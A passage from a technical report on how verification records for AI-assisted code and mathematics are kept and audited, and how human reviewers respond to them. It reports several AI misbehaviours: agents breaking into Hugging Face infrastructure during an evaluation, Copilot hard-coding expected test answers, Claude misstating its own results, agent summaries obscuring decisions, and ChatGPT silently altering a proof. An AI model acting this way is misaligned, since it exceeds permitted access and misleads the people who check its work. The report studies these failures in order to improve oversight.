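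Fritoto also shows how much a summary can omit. Before the build, a gate confirms that an SBOM exists, that all unit tests passed and that no exploitable vulnerabilities remain. Before publication, another set of rules checks the security of the build and the source, and this stage produces the summary for users. A user's tool then confirms who the verifier was, where the file came from, and the build levels of the program and its dependencies. The test results are in a separate bundle of 17 attestations that the project publishes alongside the program, so a user has to open the bundle to learn which tests ran.

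### Why adding a field for stakes is not enough

SLSA allows producers to add their own fields, so the reporting team could add one for stakes, with the entry "a wrong date wastes a few minutes, and a person reads each row". But the specification also requires users' software to ignore any field it does not recognize, which lets the format grow without breaking older tools. An ordinary tool would not recognize the reporting team's field, so it would accept the function for the insurance service as if the field were absent.

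Under SLSA's guidance for extending its build records, ignoring an extra field should never turn a rejection into an approval. A field warning that a function was checked for low-stakes use breaks that principle, because a tool that reads the field would reject the function and a tool that ignores it would approve it.

Requiring a permission is safer than relying on a warning because, if somebody deletes the permission or forgets to add it, the result is an unnecessary refusal instead of a dangerous approval. Suppose the insurance service requires the value INSURER_CHECK_LEVEL_2 in verifiedLevels. The February summary lacks it, so the function fails the last of the seven steps. SLSA permits custom values like this one if their names do not begin with "SLSA_". The insurance team still has to know that its service needs level 2, and other companies would have to agree on what the value means.

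The resourceUri field could also hold the intended use. SLSA recommends filling it with the location where users fetch the artifact, but allows another value if the producer separately tells users what to expect. The reporting team could enter an identifier for "weekly renewals report". The insurance service would expect one for "cover end dates", and the mismatch would block the function. This stretches the field beyond its normal role. It would also block a second internal report with the same low stakes until somebody issued a new summary.

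The cleanest technical solution is a new predicate type for verification records, with fields for the use and the stakes level. A tool that does not support the type cannot process the record as an ordinary summary and approve the file without checking the stakes. in-toto accepts proposals for new types. But until tools support the new one, teams would probably also issue an ordinary summary to keep their existing gates working, and those gates would check only that summary.

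All of these remedies require the receiving team to demand the right level, identifier or predicate type. SLSA's *dependency provenance*, a working draft, starts on the receiving side instead. When a platform admits a dependency, it records where the dependency came from, what identity checks it passed and which admission policies the platform applied. The insurance team could set such a policy for anything that helps determine when cover ends, and the record would show whether the function had met it. The draft covers only dependencies that pass through a platform, so it would not help if the developer pasted the function into the service's own code.

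### Two threats on SLSA's list

SLSA's list of software threats, which includes a proposed defense for each, covers the copying of a reviewed change to another context. In SLSA's example, an attacker makes a private copy of a project, gets an accomplice to approve a malicious change there, and then submits the approved change to the original project. The defense is to treat an approval as valid only in the context where it was given. The highest level of SLSA's source code requirements has the original project conduct its own two-person review, even if the change was already approved in the copy.

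The same rule would help with an honest mistake. When the developer brings the date function into the insurance service's repository, that repository requires a new review even though the reporting team has accepted the code. Nobody has to estimate stakes or read the February record, because the move between repositories triggers the review. But the rule does not cover a change of use inside one repository. If the reporting team adds a script that cancels contracts automatically, reviewers would see the new script but not the unchanged date function.

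Even when a review is required, the reviewer may approve changes without actually reviewing them. This threat, known as rubber stamping, is also on the list, but SLSA states that it does not currently address it. A reviewer could approve the date function in two seconds, and the approval would look the same in the record as one given after an hour of testing.

Automatic tests are harder to rubber-stamp, but they can meet a coverage requirement and still miss a fault. SLSA's example of a technical control is a requirement that tests cover at least 95% of a project's code. A faulty function might consist of a single line that adds one to a date's year. A test with any ordinary date runs that line and achieves 100% coverage without trying 29 February, the date on which the function fails.

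### Data lineage

Data lineage records which data and processes produced which other data. The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general model for data lineage, in 2013. In PROV, entities are things such as files and tables, activities are processes that happen over time, and agents are the people, organizations or programs responsible. Links between them record, for example, that an activity used one entity and generated another.

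The analyst's check and the later uses of the date function could form a graph like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's comparison | Date function, ledger | Test result |
| Weekly report run | Date function, contract list | Renewals report |
| Build of the insurance service | Date function, developer's code | Insurance service |
| Nightly calculation | Insurance service, policy records | Table of cover end dates |
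| Claims screening | Table of cover end dates, new claims | List of rejected claims |
| Customer mailing | Table of cover end dates, address list | Renewal letters |

Suppose someone now discovers the leap-day error. To find everything the error may have affected, a program marks the date function as suspect, looks for every activity that used it, and marks what those activities generated. That adds the test result, the renewals report and the insurance service. The program then repeats the search from the newly marked items. The second round adds the table of cover end dates, and the third adds the rejected claims and the letters. The fourth adds nothing, so the search ends. The program needs to follow each link at most once, so the search is practical even for very large graphs.

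The search finds everything the error could have affected, which is usually more than it did affect. For example, the test result is downstream of the function but is still correct. PROV similarly distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. Its example is a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. Likewise, the leap-day error did not affect the renewal letters if they take only customers' names from the table.

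Once the team has used the lineage graph to find the right table, a record of the check's scope can narrow the search to particular rows. Suppose the table has 500,000 contracts, with start dates spread evenly over a four-year cycle. If the team knows that the error affects only contracts starting on 29 February, it has to correct about 342 of them.

PROV describes relationships in general, while OpenLineage, an open standard from the LF AI & Data Foundation, collects them from working data systems. It tracks datasets, jobs and runs, where a run is one execution of a job. When a run starts, finishes or fails, the software sends an event with the time, the run's identifier, the job's name, and the datasets it read and wrote. Optional metadata blocks, called facets, can record which input columns each output column came from, or where the job's source code is kept.

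OpenLineage treats code as part of a job rather than as a dataset, so the date function would not appear as an input to the nightly calculation. The team could use an SBOM or the source code facet to find the services that contain the function, then use OpenLineage to find the data those services produced.

Lineage handles a change of use better than the other formats because its graph grows each time software that reads the data sends a new event. If the reporting team starts to cancel contracts automatically from the weekly report, and the cancellation job sends events to OpenLineage, the graph gains a link from the report to a process that affects customers. A program could search for links from anything checked only at level 1 to any job that needs level 2, and alert somebody before the next run.

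That warning depends on complete reporting and on someone having labeled the cancellation job. If an employee reads the report and cancels the contracts by hand, or if the insurance developer copies the function from a shared folder, no event connects the old use to the new one, and the graph looks complete without its most important link.

PROV can represent the analyst's comparison as an activity with a time, an agent, the inputs and the plan the analyst followed. It could also include the 40 rows as an entity, which would preserve their dates. OpenLineage has a facet for data quality tests, which lists each test, the column it concerned and whether it succeeded. In either format, a team would have to define its own attributes for intended use and stakes. Neither standard requires a signature, so the reliability of an entry also depends on who can write to the system that stores it.

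### Content credentials

C2PA's Content Credentials are signed histories that accompany images, recordings or documents. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the standard's version as 2.4 and lists common image, video and audio formats, along with PDF and Office documents. The weekly report's PDF could contain its credential, while the date function's source code would probably need one in a separate file. The standard allows this, and the file can be stored next to the artifact or online.

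C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how software creates and validates a record, called a manifest, for a file. The software that creates the file writes assertions, which are statements about such things as when it created the file and whether it used AI. One assertion must be a hard binding, which uses a digest to tie the record to the file's exact content. The software then writes a claim that refers to all the assertions, and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest. To validate the file later, a program checks the signature and compares the content with the hard binding.

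The outcome of checking a C2PA credential can be "valid" or "trusted". A valid credential is intact, but its signer may be unknown to C2PA. A trusted one is intact and comes from a signer on C2PA's Trust List. Neither outcome depends on whether the recorded history is true, because the credentials show only whether it is well-formed and free of tampering (C2PA, 2025).

If somebody later puts a chart from the report into a presentation, the presentation's manifest can list the report as an ingredient and refer to the report's manifest. These references form a lineage graph in C2PA. If an edit goes unrecorded, a later signer may still attach a new credential, and C2PA suggests that readers can rely on that signer despite the gap. The standard also lets software prune or summarize part of the history while keeping a label for AI-generated material. If the removed part included a note about the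 analyst's check, the new credential would still be valid.

The fields for AI mostly concern origin. One separates fully AI-generated content from content that combines human and AI work, and there is a separate value for human edits. That value would not record the analyst's check, which compared 40 dates, found no mismatch and changed nothing. A newer assertion for AI disclosure can name the model and its type, and C2PA says it also covers the scientific domain and the degree of human oversight. The degree of oversight is the closest of these to a verification record, but it does not identify which dates a person looked at or what decision the check was meant to support.

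Software can add its own fields to the actions in a manifest, so a team could include the rest of the minimal record. As with SLSA's summaries, these fields would be useful only to people whose tools can read them.

Of the format families, only C2PA has methods for finding a lost record. A watermark, hidden in the image or sound, may survive a screenshot and point to the stored original. A fingerprint is a value that software calculates from the pixels or the sound wave and stores with the credential, so nothing has to be hidden in the file. Software later searches for a close match. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or forge watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. It recommends combining these methods with the embedded record.

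Recovery is more useful for origin than for verification. A slightly compressed copy of a photograph still shows the same scene, so the original's history is still informative. But a function that adds two to the year looks almost identical to one that adds one, and a screenshot of the weekly report may cut off the column heading that explains what a date means. A close match can lead the developer to the February record, but she still has to establish whether the difference between the two versions affects what the analyst checked.

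### The four families compared

In the table, "custom" means a team would have to define its own entry, so ordinary software would not act on it. An entry with a named field may still be optional.

| Minimal record | Bills of materials | Signed attestations | Data lineage | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | Named field | Required | Custom in PROV | Required, through the hard binding |
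| Property checked | Requirements and claims | Test names or the policy | Plan in PROV, data tests in OpenLineage | Custom |
| Method | Evidence and formulation | Test configuration or the policy | Activity, inputs and plan in PROV | Custom |
| Checker | Assessor in CycloneDX | Verifier and signer | Agent in PROV | Signer of the history, who may not have checked anything |
| Date | Date of the document or evidence | Optional in SLSA's summary | Time of the activity or run | Time of creation or editing, not of a check |
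| Result | Conformance and evidence | PASSED or FAILED, or a test result | Success of each data test in OpenLineage | Custom |
| Intended use | Through an organization's own standard | Only by agreement, through a custom level or resourceUri | Custom, though later uses can appear as new links | Custom |
| Stakes assumed | Levels in an organization's own standard; SPDX's risk field covers only AI systems | Custom level | Custom | Custom |
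| Known limits | Counter-evidence in CycloneDX; SPDX's limitation field covers only AI | Custom | Custom | Custom |

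## Audits of content: whether records of AI-generated work are true

A record can have a field for every part of a check and still contain false entries. Few people have audited whether records of AI-generated work are accurate, and their findings point to two problems. Some entries are false, and others are true but describe a narrower check than the reader assumes.

### Records made while the work is under way

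OpenFab is an experimental open-source tool that creates a record as an AI system writes code. According to the TODO Group, it turns a plain-language request into a specification with acceptance criteria that a program can test, then writes or changes the code and runs the tests. If they pass, OpenFab signs an attestation that builds on in-toto and SLSA. A set number of people, such as two out of five maintainers, must also approve the change before it becomes part of the project. The attestation travels with the repository, so another company can verify it offline or after the code has moved to a different hosting service.

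If the signing keys are secure, an OpenFab attestation for the date function would be good evidence that certain tests ran on this exact file and passed, and that certain people approved it. But OpenFab derives the tests from its own reading of the request. From "return the end date, one year later", it could require that the year go up by one while the day and month stay the same. The faulty function meets that requirement for every start date, so every entry in the record would be true even though the function turns 29 February into a date that does not exist. A human approver might notice the mistake, unless they approved the file without reviewing it.

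Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a specification meant to show whether the software named in a record is the software that ran. OPAQUE, a company that sells technology for protecting data during processing, developed the specification, and the Linux Foundation oversees it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that a TRACE record links an AI agent's runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tools, and that computer hardware authenticates the result.

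Hardware evidence of this kind generally works in three steps. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key inside the chip. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected value for the approved software. Whoever depends on the result then accepts or rejects it based on this comparison. TRACE also uses a feature of AMD processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company that owns the computer can't read what the agent is working on.

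OPAQUE bases its case for TRACE partly on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE has a product to sell, but its argument also applies to the February check, since a handwritten note naming a comparison script doesn't prove that anybody ran it.

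With a TRACE record, the insurance developer could be confident that the approved script ran under the approved policy. The developer would still not know whether 40 rows were enough, and a data classification such as "customer data" would not reveal that no contract began on 29 February. TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated builds can inflate such counts, and a download does not show that anyone reads the records.

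### A true result about a different claim

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* divides every check into three parts: the claim somebody states in words, the "artefact" the tool actually runs, and the verdict the tool reports. "Artefact" has a narrower sense than usual here, meaning the theorem, script or model that is run. A well-tested tool ensures that the verdict is correct for what ran, but no tool ensures that what ran matches the claim. In the running example, the claim is that the function returns the right end date, and the tool ran a comparison of 40 rows. The verdict, "40 of 40 matched", is correct about those rows but does not establish that the function returns the right end date.

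The best-documented examples come from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms. But AI systems increasingly translate proofs into Lean from ordinary mathematical language, and they may change the argument when they do.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an error in a written proof can disappear when AI translates the proof into Lean. Their example uses the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean,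 it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but a "verified in Lean" entry in the written proof's record would be false, because Lean checked a different argument.

A subtler mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest theorem in the Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result that applies only to smoother functions. Lean still proves the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written lemma is wrong. But if a mathematician applied the paper's lemma to a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives, the Lean check would not cover that use.

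Small choices in translating mathematics into Lean can have similar effects. Lean's mathematical library defines the greatest lower bound of an empty set as 0, so a quantity that does not exist can look well defined. If an AI system reads "odd" as "prime", the altered statement still compiles.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* extends the pattern to other fields. A statistical script may use a different test, sample, exclusion rule or correction for multiple comparisons from the one in the accompanying paper, and the software will still calculate its result correctly. A program may pass all its tests without meeting the requirement. When researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the AI solutions that had passed no longer did.

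The framework proposes an audit that gives each claim one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | The audit found no difference between the claim and what the tool ran | "These 40 end dates match the ledger", tested with the analyst's script |
| PROOF-CHANGED | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's | The polynomial that ChatGPT factored correctly |
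| STATEMENT-CHANGED | The tool's result answers a different question | The lemma that needs an extra derivative in Lean |
| UNDECIDED | The audit cannot establish whether the two match | "The largest value is 0.37", when the author has not said whether the figure is rounded |
| NOT PROVEN | A faithful attempt failed, and the audit lists the gaps | "The function is right for every start date", after a test of all 1,461 dates fails on 29 February |

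If several verdicts apply, the worst one counts. STATEMENT-CHANGED is the worst, because a reader would take the result as an answer to the original question. The analyst's 40 rows would get that verdict if the record's claim were "the function computes end dates correctly", even though the same run is faithful to another wording of the claim.

The framework freezes the claim's wording before any tool runs so that no one can swap in an easier claim. An auditor later writes a plain sentence describing what ran and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one condition or data item at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, it never depended on what was changed. For example, if someone deliberately broke the date function for all start dates in February, the comparison of 40 rows would still pass, which would show that it had not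 tested February.

No program can perform this audit perfectly on every possible text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. A fallible method can still find many mismatches. ChatGPT itself located the discrepancy between *m* + 4 and *m* + 5 in under four minutes, though this was easier than a full audit because the request named the lemma and mentioned the suspicion.

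The figure of 0.37 in the table comes from a trial on two claims. One claim was that 0.37 is the largest value of *x*e^−*x* for nonnegative *x*. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The tools tested both readings. The trial stopped before the audit stage, so nobody has measured how accurate the five verdicts are. The same AI system wrote the versions for all three tools, so they could share a misreading.

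Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar risk in the company's own project, where a mistake in the part of the formal text that the proof relies on but does not verify had weakened a theorem. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool to audit the text.

### How much depends on the stated limits

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical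 proofs*.

The remaining 58% of main results had no Lean version. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions formal versions of "many of the proofs", which is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean most of them. The repository is more informative because it gives the percentage and includes a warning that some results without a Lean version could have problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects possibly serious errors in some proofs, and he is concerned about the results that have no Lean version.

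Even an accurate percentage for the whole collection is little help in judging a particular manuscript. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest and only one verified in Lean. Whether the rate is one in seven or one in 30, it is far below 42%, although the sample is small. Someone who wants to build on one result needs a record for that result that includes the exact theorem Lean checked.

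The record also has to identify the version. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI issues corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. The withdrawn manuscripts in the repository now include notices about the error, but a copy downloaded on 6 October lacks the notice and still matches its original digest.

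A proof's limits matter even when a computer has checked the whole proof. For example, an AI system might prove that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Such a proof is much stronger than testing samples because it covers every input within the limit. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or wrong answers that cause no memory error. If the AI system patched a bug before completing the proof, the proof applies to the patched program, not the release that a company already uses.

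A proof about the date function could be equally rigorous and have an equally important limit. Suppose an AI system proved that the function returns the correct end date for all 1,095 start dates from 2025 through 2027. The proof would be valid because none of those years contains 29 February, but the function would fail on the next leap day, in 2028. A record that included the date range would show the developer where to test next, but one that contained only the words "formally verified" would probably discourage further testing.

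For this reason, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* bases the wording of a result on the evidence for it. A tool may report "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" for a test of particular cases, and "numerically supported" for an approximate calculation. Under this rule, the analyst's result would be labeled "checked on examples", so a reader would at least have reason to ask which examples.

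### How often an AI system's statements are accurate

Many records will include an AI system's statements about its own work. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured the accuracy of such statements in one project, a 21,000-line Python tool that recovers message formats from Apple's software. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all the code and tests over several weeks in response to 678 instructions from a user.

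Leith used an AI model to split Claude's 678 responses into 9,967 short statements, then kept the 6,818 that a reader would be most likely to notice, such as those in concluding paragraphs and summary tables. For a sample of about 3,900, a script and an AI model gathered evidence from the project. They tested factual statements by running, searching or reading the code as it stood when Claude made the statement. For diagnoses and proposed fixes, they looked at what happened in later versions. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each judged the statements. A person reviewed 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement.

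| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or verifying a fact | 2,321 of 2,461 | 94.3% | 93.3–95.2% |
| Explaining how existing code works | 381 of 418 | 91.1% | 88.0–93.5% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 275 of 308 | 89.3% | 85.3–92.3% |
| Proposing a design fix | 565 of 712 | 79.4% | 76.2–82.2% |

These are Claude's verdicts, and Codex's differ by less than two percentage points. The figure for design fixes understates their accuracy because Leith counts a proposal as accurate only if the user adopted it and it worked. The total therefore includes 107 proposals that the user never adopted, perhaps because of their cost or risk. Without those, the accuracy is 93.4%.

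The first row is the most relevant to verification records, since it includes statements such as "Full suite green: 1174 passed, 0 failed." An accuracy of 94.3% is high for one statement but less reassuring for a record with several. If a record contained five factual statements with that accuracy, each independent of the others, all five would be accurate in about 75% of cases. Using 75% instead of 90% as the chance that the record is true would lower the result of the illustrative six-step chain from about 53% to 44%. In Leith's data, between 21.6% and 23.0% of whole responses contained at least one inaccurate statement, even excluding design fixes.

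These errors occur in real work, often enough that a reader should not accept an AI system's account without evidence, but one codebase is not enough to estimate the error rate in other projects. The intervals in the table reflect only the sampling of statements within this project, not differences between models, tasks or users. The tool analyzes compiled code with little documentation, which may have made explanations unusually difficult. Claude also made these statements in conversation, and an AI system that fills in fixed fields for a later reader might do better or worse.

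### Self-reports and records from the system that ran the check

One of Claude's errors in Leith's project shows why the source of an entry matters. Claude stated that four functions ran millions of times, but 33 seconds earlier it had counted the calls and found that the busiest function ran 296,681 times. The count was correct and Claude introduced the error when describing it, so a record that copied the count directly would have been right.

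Records of a whole project can also be unreliable. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (May 2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues used AI agents at Idaho National Laboratory to build two test cases for a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion plants. Their procedure called for complete machine-readable logs of each session and summaries that people could read. They reported that the AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured" the agent's actual decisions in notable ways.

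Bhave and colleagues give no count, and two test cases are too few to show how common the problem is. The weakness is still serious because a busy reviewer is more likely to open the summary than the log. If another AI system then summarizes the summary, more of the history could be lost. The researchers suggest instructing the agent to preserve critical decisions, but they also found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. For mandatory requirements, they prefer a pre-commit hook, a small program that runs automatically before a change is saved to the version history. A hook can add the full log even if the agent does not.

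A log that the system writes itself is better evidence of what ran, but it can accurately record a bad check. In Leith's project, 15 of 105 rounds of code writing introduced an error that the tests later exposed. The new test was wrong in eight of those rounds, the code was wrong in four, and in the other three Claude had not updated older tests after a correct change. Claude wrote both the code and the tests, so if a misunderstanding affected both in the same way, the tests would have passed and these figures would not include the error. At Idaho National Laboratory, an agent left a term out of an equation because the published paper was ambiguous about it. The automatic checks missed the omission, but human review and extensive testing exposed it.

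The reliability of system records also depends on who controls the system. The attackers in the TanStack case took over a genuine release process and obtained valid signatures. Hardware evidence such as TRACE makes it harder for a computer's owner to misreport which software ran, but it does not improve a poor test. If the record includes the script and its inputs, the developer can rerun the check instead of trusting an account of it.

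That works only if the material still exists. Claude's session transcripts disappear after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some before noticing. In the running example, the developer finds the function nine months after the check, when a link to the February transcript would no longer work. The record therefore needs its own copy of the 40 rows and the comparison script.

For the date function, the test system should therefore record the digest, the inputs, the time and the result directly, without an AI system restating them. The analyst still has to supply the intended use and the stakes, which rerunning the test cannot confirm, because the test run does not show that the dates will go into a weekly report or that a person will read each row.

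## Experiments and surveys with human reviewers

The insurance developer could respond to an accurate February record by testing more dates, testing fewer, or carrying on as before. Researchers have measured such responses in several ways, which don't always agree. A reviewer can spend longer on a file without finding more errors, or think less of its author without reading it any differently. Most of the experiments vary only an origin label, which tells reviewers that an AI system wrote or helped write some code, so they are indirect evidence about how people respond to the record of a check.

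### Labels about who wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that people fixed more bugs on average when told that the code came from an AI system. They asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair three Java projects containing faulty code from the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They told a random half beforehand that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed an average of 57.7% of the 12 bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, a difference of one or two bugs per person. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized the code was AI-generated.

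The informed group also seemed to search harder. They used code-tracing tools, such as jumping to a variable's definition, 4.6 times per task, compared with 2.8 in the other group. But with so few participants, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 8% of such experiments. The evidence for a difference in bugs fixed is stronger (*p* = 0.042), but Tang and colleagues compared the groups on roughly 20 measures, and about one of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

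More tracing is also different from more testing. The reported differences do not include running the program or using the debugger. Tracing could show the insurance developer how the date function is built, but the developer would find the leap-day error only if they thought of 29 February.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labeling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code itself. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organizations each reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not others.

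Participants looked at labeled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage and about five seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage with complicated conditions. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far the eye jumps from one resting point to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no credible effect on jump length. The researchers had planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but did not count how many each person found, so the study does not show whether the extra time exposed any errors.

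Two larger experiments detected no effect of a label. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI system. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions at either level of complexity.

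This result does not rule out a modest effect. If half of the participants saw each label, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference in acceptance rates, but would often miss a smaller one.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code (1,788 reviews in total). Each piece came with a commit message, the short note that accompanies a change. The study randomly varied whether the message said that the author had used AI or had not, and whether a job title presented the author as junior or senior. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. For ratings of the author's competence, the effect size was *d* = −0.07, where 0.2 usually counts as small.

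Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to someone with a senior job title. But they left about as many comments for senior authors as for junior ones, so metadata can change what reviewers think of code without visibly changing how they review it. Comment counts are a crude measure of checking, however. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the experiment Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one.

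### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in what they asked people to do and in how they disclosed the origin:

| Experiment | Task | How participants learned the origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Find and repair bugs, with 20 minutes per project | Researchers told them before they started | More bugs fixed, and some signs of more searching |
| Khojah and colleagues | Review four files, with up to 10 minutes for each | A highlighted comment around the passage, including the prompt | Longer reading, with no change in how closely people scanned the code |
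| Singh and colleagues | Accept or reject one proposed revision | A label on the revision | No supported effect |
| Butler and colleagues | Rate four pieces of code and their authors | A sentence in the commit message | No detected effect |

The repair task gave participants the most opportunity to use the information. Copilot had made mistakes that people found strange, such as giving a lion feathers. In another project, it had copied the expected answers to the sample tests into the program instead of writing code to calculate them. The copied values confused one participant, who at first thought they had some special meaning. Someone who knows that an AI system wrote the code has less reason to assume that an odd line serves a purpose. The label in the eye-tracking experiment could not provide this clue, because people had written the code, including its faults.

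A label's effect may also depend on whether reviewers notice it. Butler and colleagues did not highlight the disclosure or test whether participants noticed it. Some did, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. If many others overlooked it, the experiment would underestimate the effect of a label that people read. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to put information about origin where the review happens. A verification record stored in a separate file is easier to miss than a commit message, which is already close to the review.

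The more prominent label in the eye-tracking experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as background, and others as a requirement, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. This is the most encouraging result here for verification records, because the fifth of the six conditions requires a similar comparison between the recorded use and the new one. The participants had both the prompt and the code it described in front of them, but the new use is not recorded in the file.

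The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Only eight of the 28 people in the repair experiment had used Copilot before, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent (*d* = −0.31). That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (*d* = −0.46), with almost none among those who had (*d* = −0.02). The Microsoft result rules out a penalty as large as the overall penalty at the Chinese company.

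Familiarity is a good explanation for the difference in opinions of authors, but there is less evidence that it affects checking. If it does, origin labels will probably have less effect as AI use spreads, because reviewers can't use a label that applies to nearly every file to decide which files need more attention. A record of what somebody checked would not have this problem, since it differs from file to file.

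The experiments do not show which explanation matters most, because they differ in task, visibility and participants all at once. They also measured different outcomes. For example, an engineer at Microsoft might have read the AI-labeled code for 60% longer and still given it the same rating.

### What reviewers say they do

Surveys suggest a much stronger response. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI systems. Of these, 61.1% reported that they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. Their answers to more specific questions also differed:

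| Reported practice | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve the change and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
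| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents reported using tests more for AI-written code but being less willing to approve it based on them. They might not accept "40 of 40 rows matched" as sufficient, but might rerun the analyst's comparison if the record included the script. One respondent trusted only the code, not "LLM-generated evidence", which is a reason for the record to show clearly whether a person or an AI system did the checking.

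Rahman and colleagues asked which information would most help a review. For AI-generated changes, 33.9% chose a statement that somebody can explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human-written changes. About the same share chose a named maintenance owner in both cases (12.6% and 13.8%). This suggests that, in the February record, a statement from the analyst about what they can vouch for would help a reviewer more than "checked by a named analyst".

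The companion paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also has 239 respondents from 31 countries. It apparently draws on the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. Respondents said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on a limited scope, validation beyond the automatic tests, and an identifiable person who would remain responsible for the code after the project accepted it.

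These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiment on 385 participants, in which an AI label had no supported effect on what reviewers accepted. The difference comes partly from the questions. As Rahman and colleagues point out, an experiment changes only the label, whereas a survey respondent may imagine a large AI-written change from a stranger who can't explain it. A reviewer could therefore be right to demand more evidence in that situation while ignoring a bare label on a small revision.

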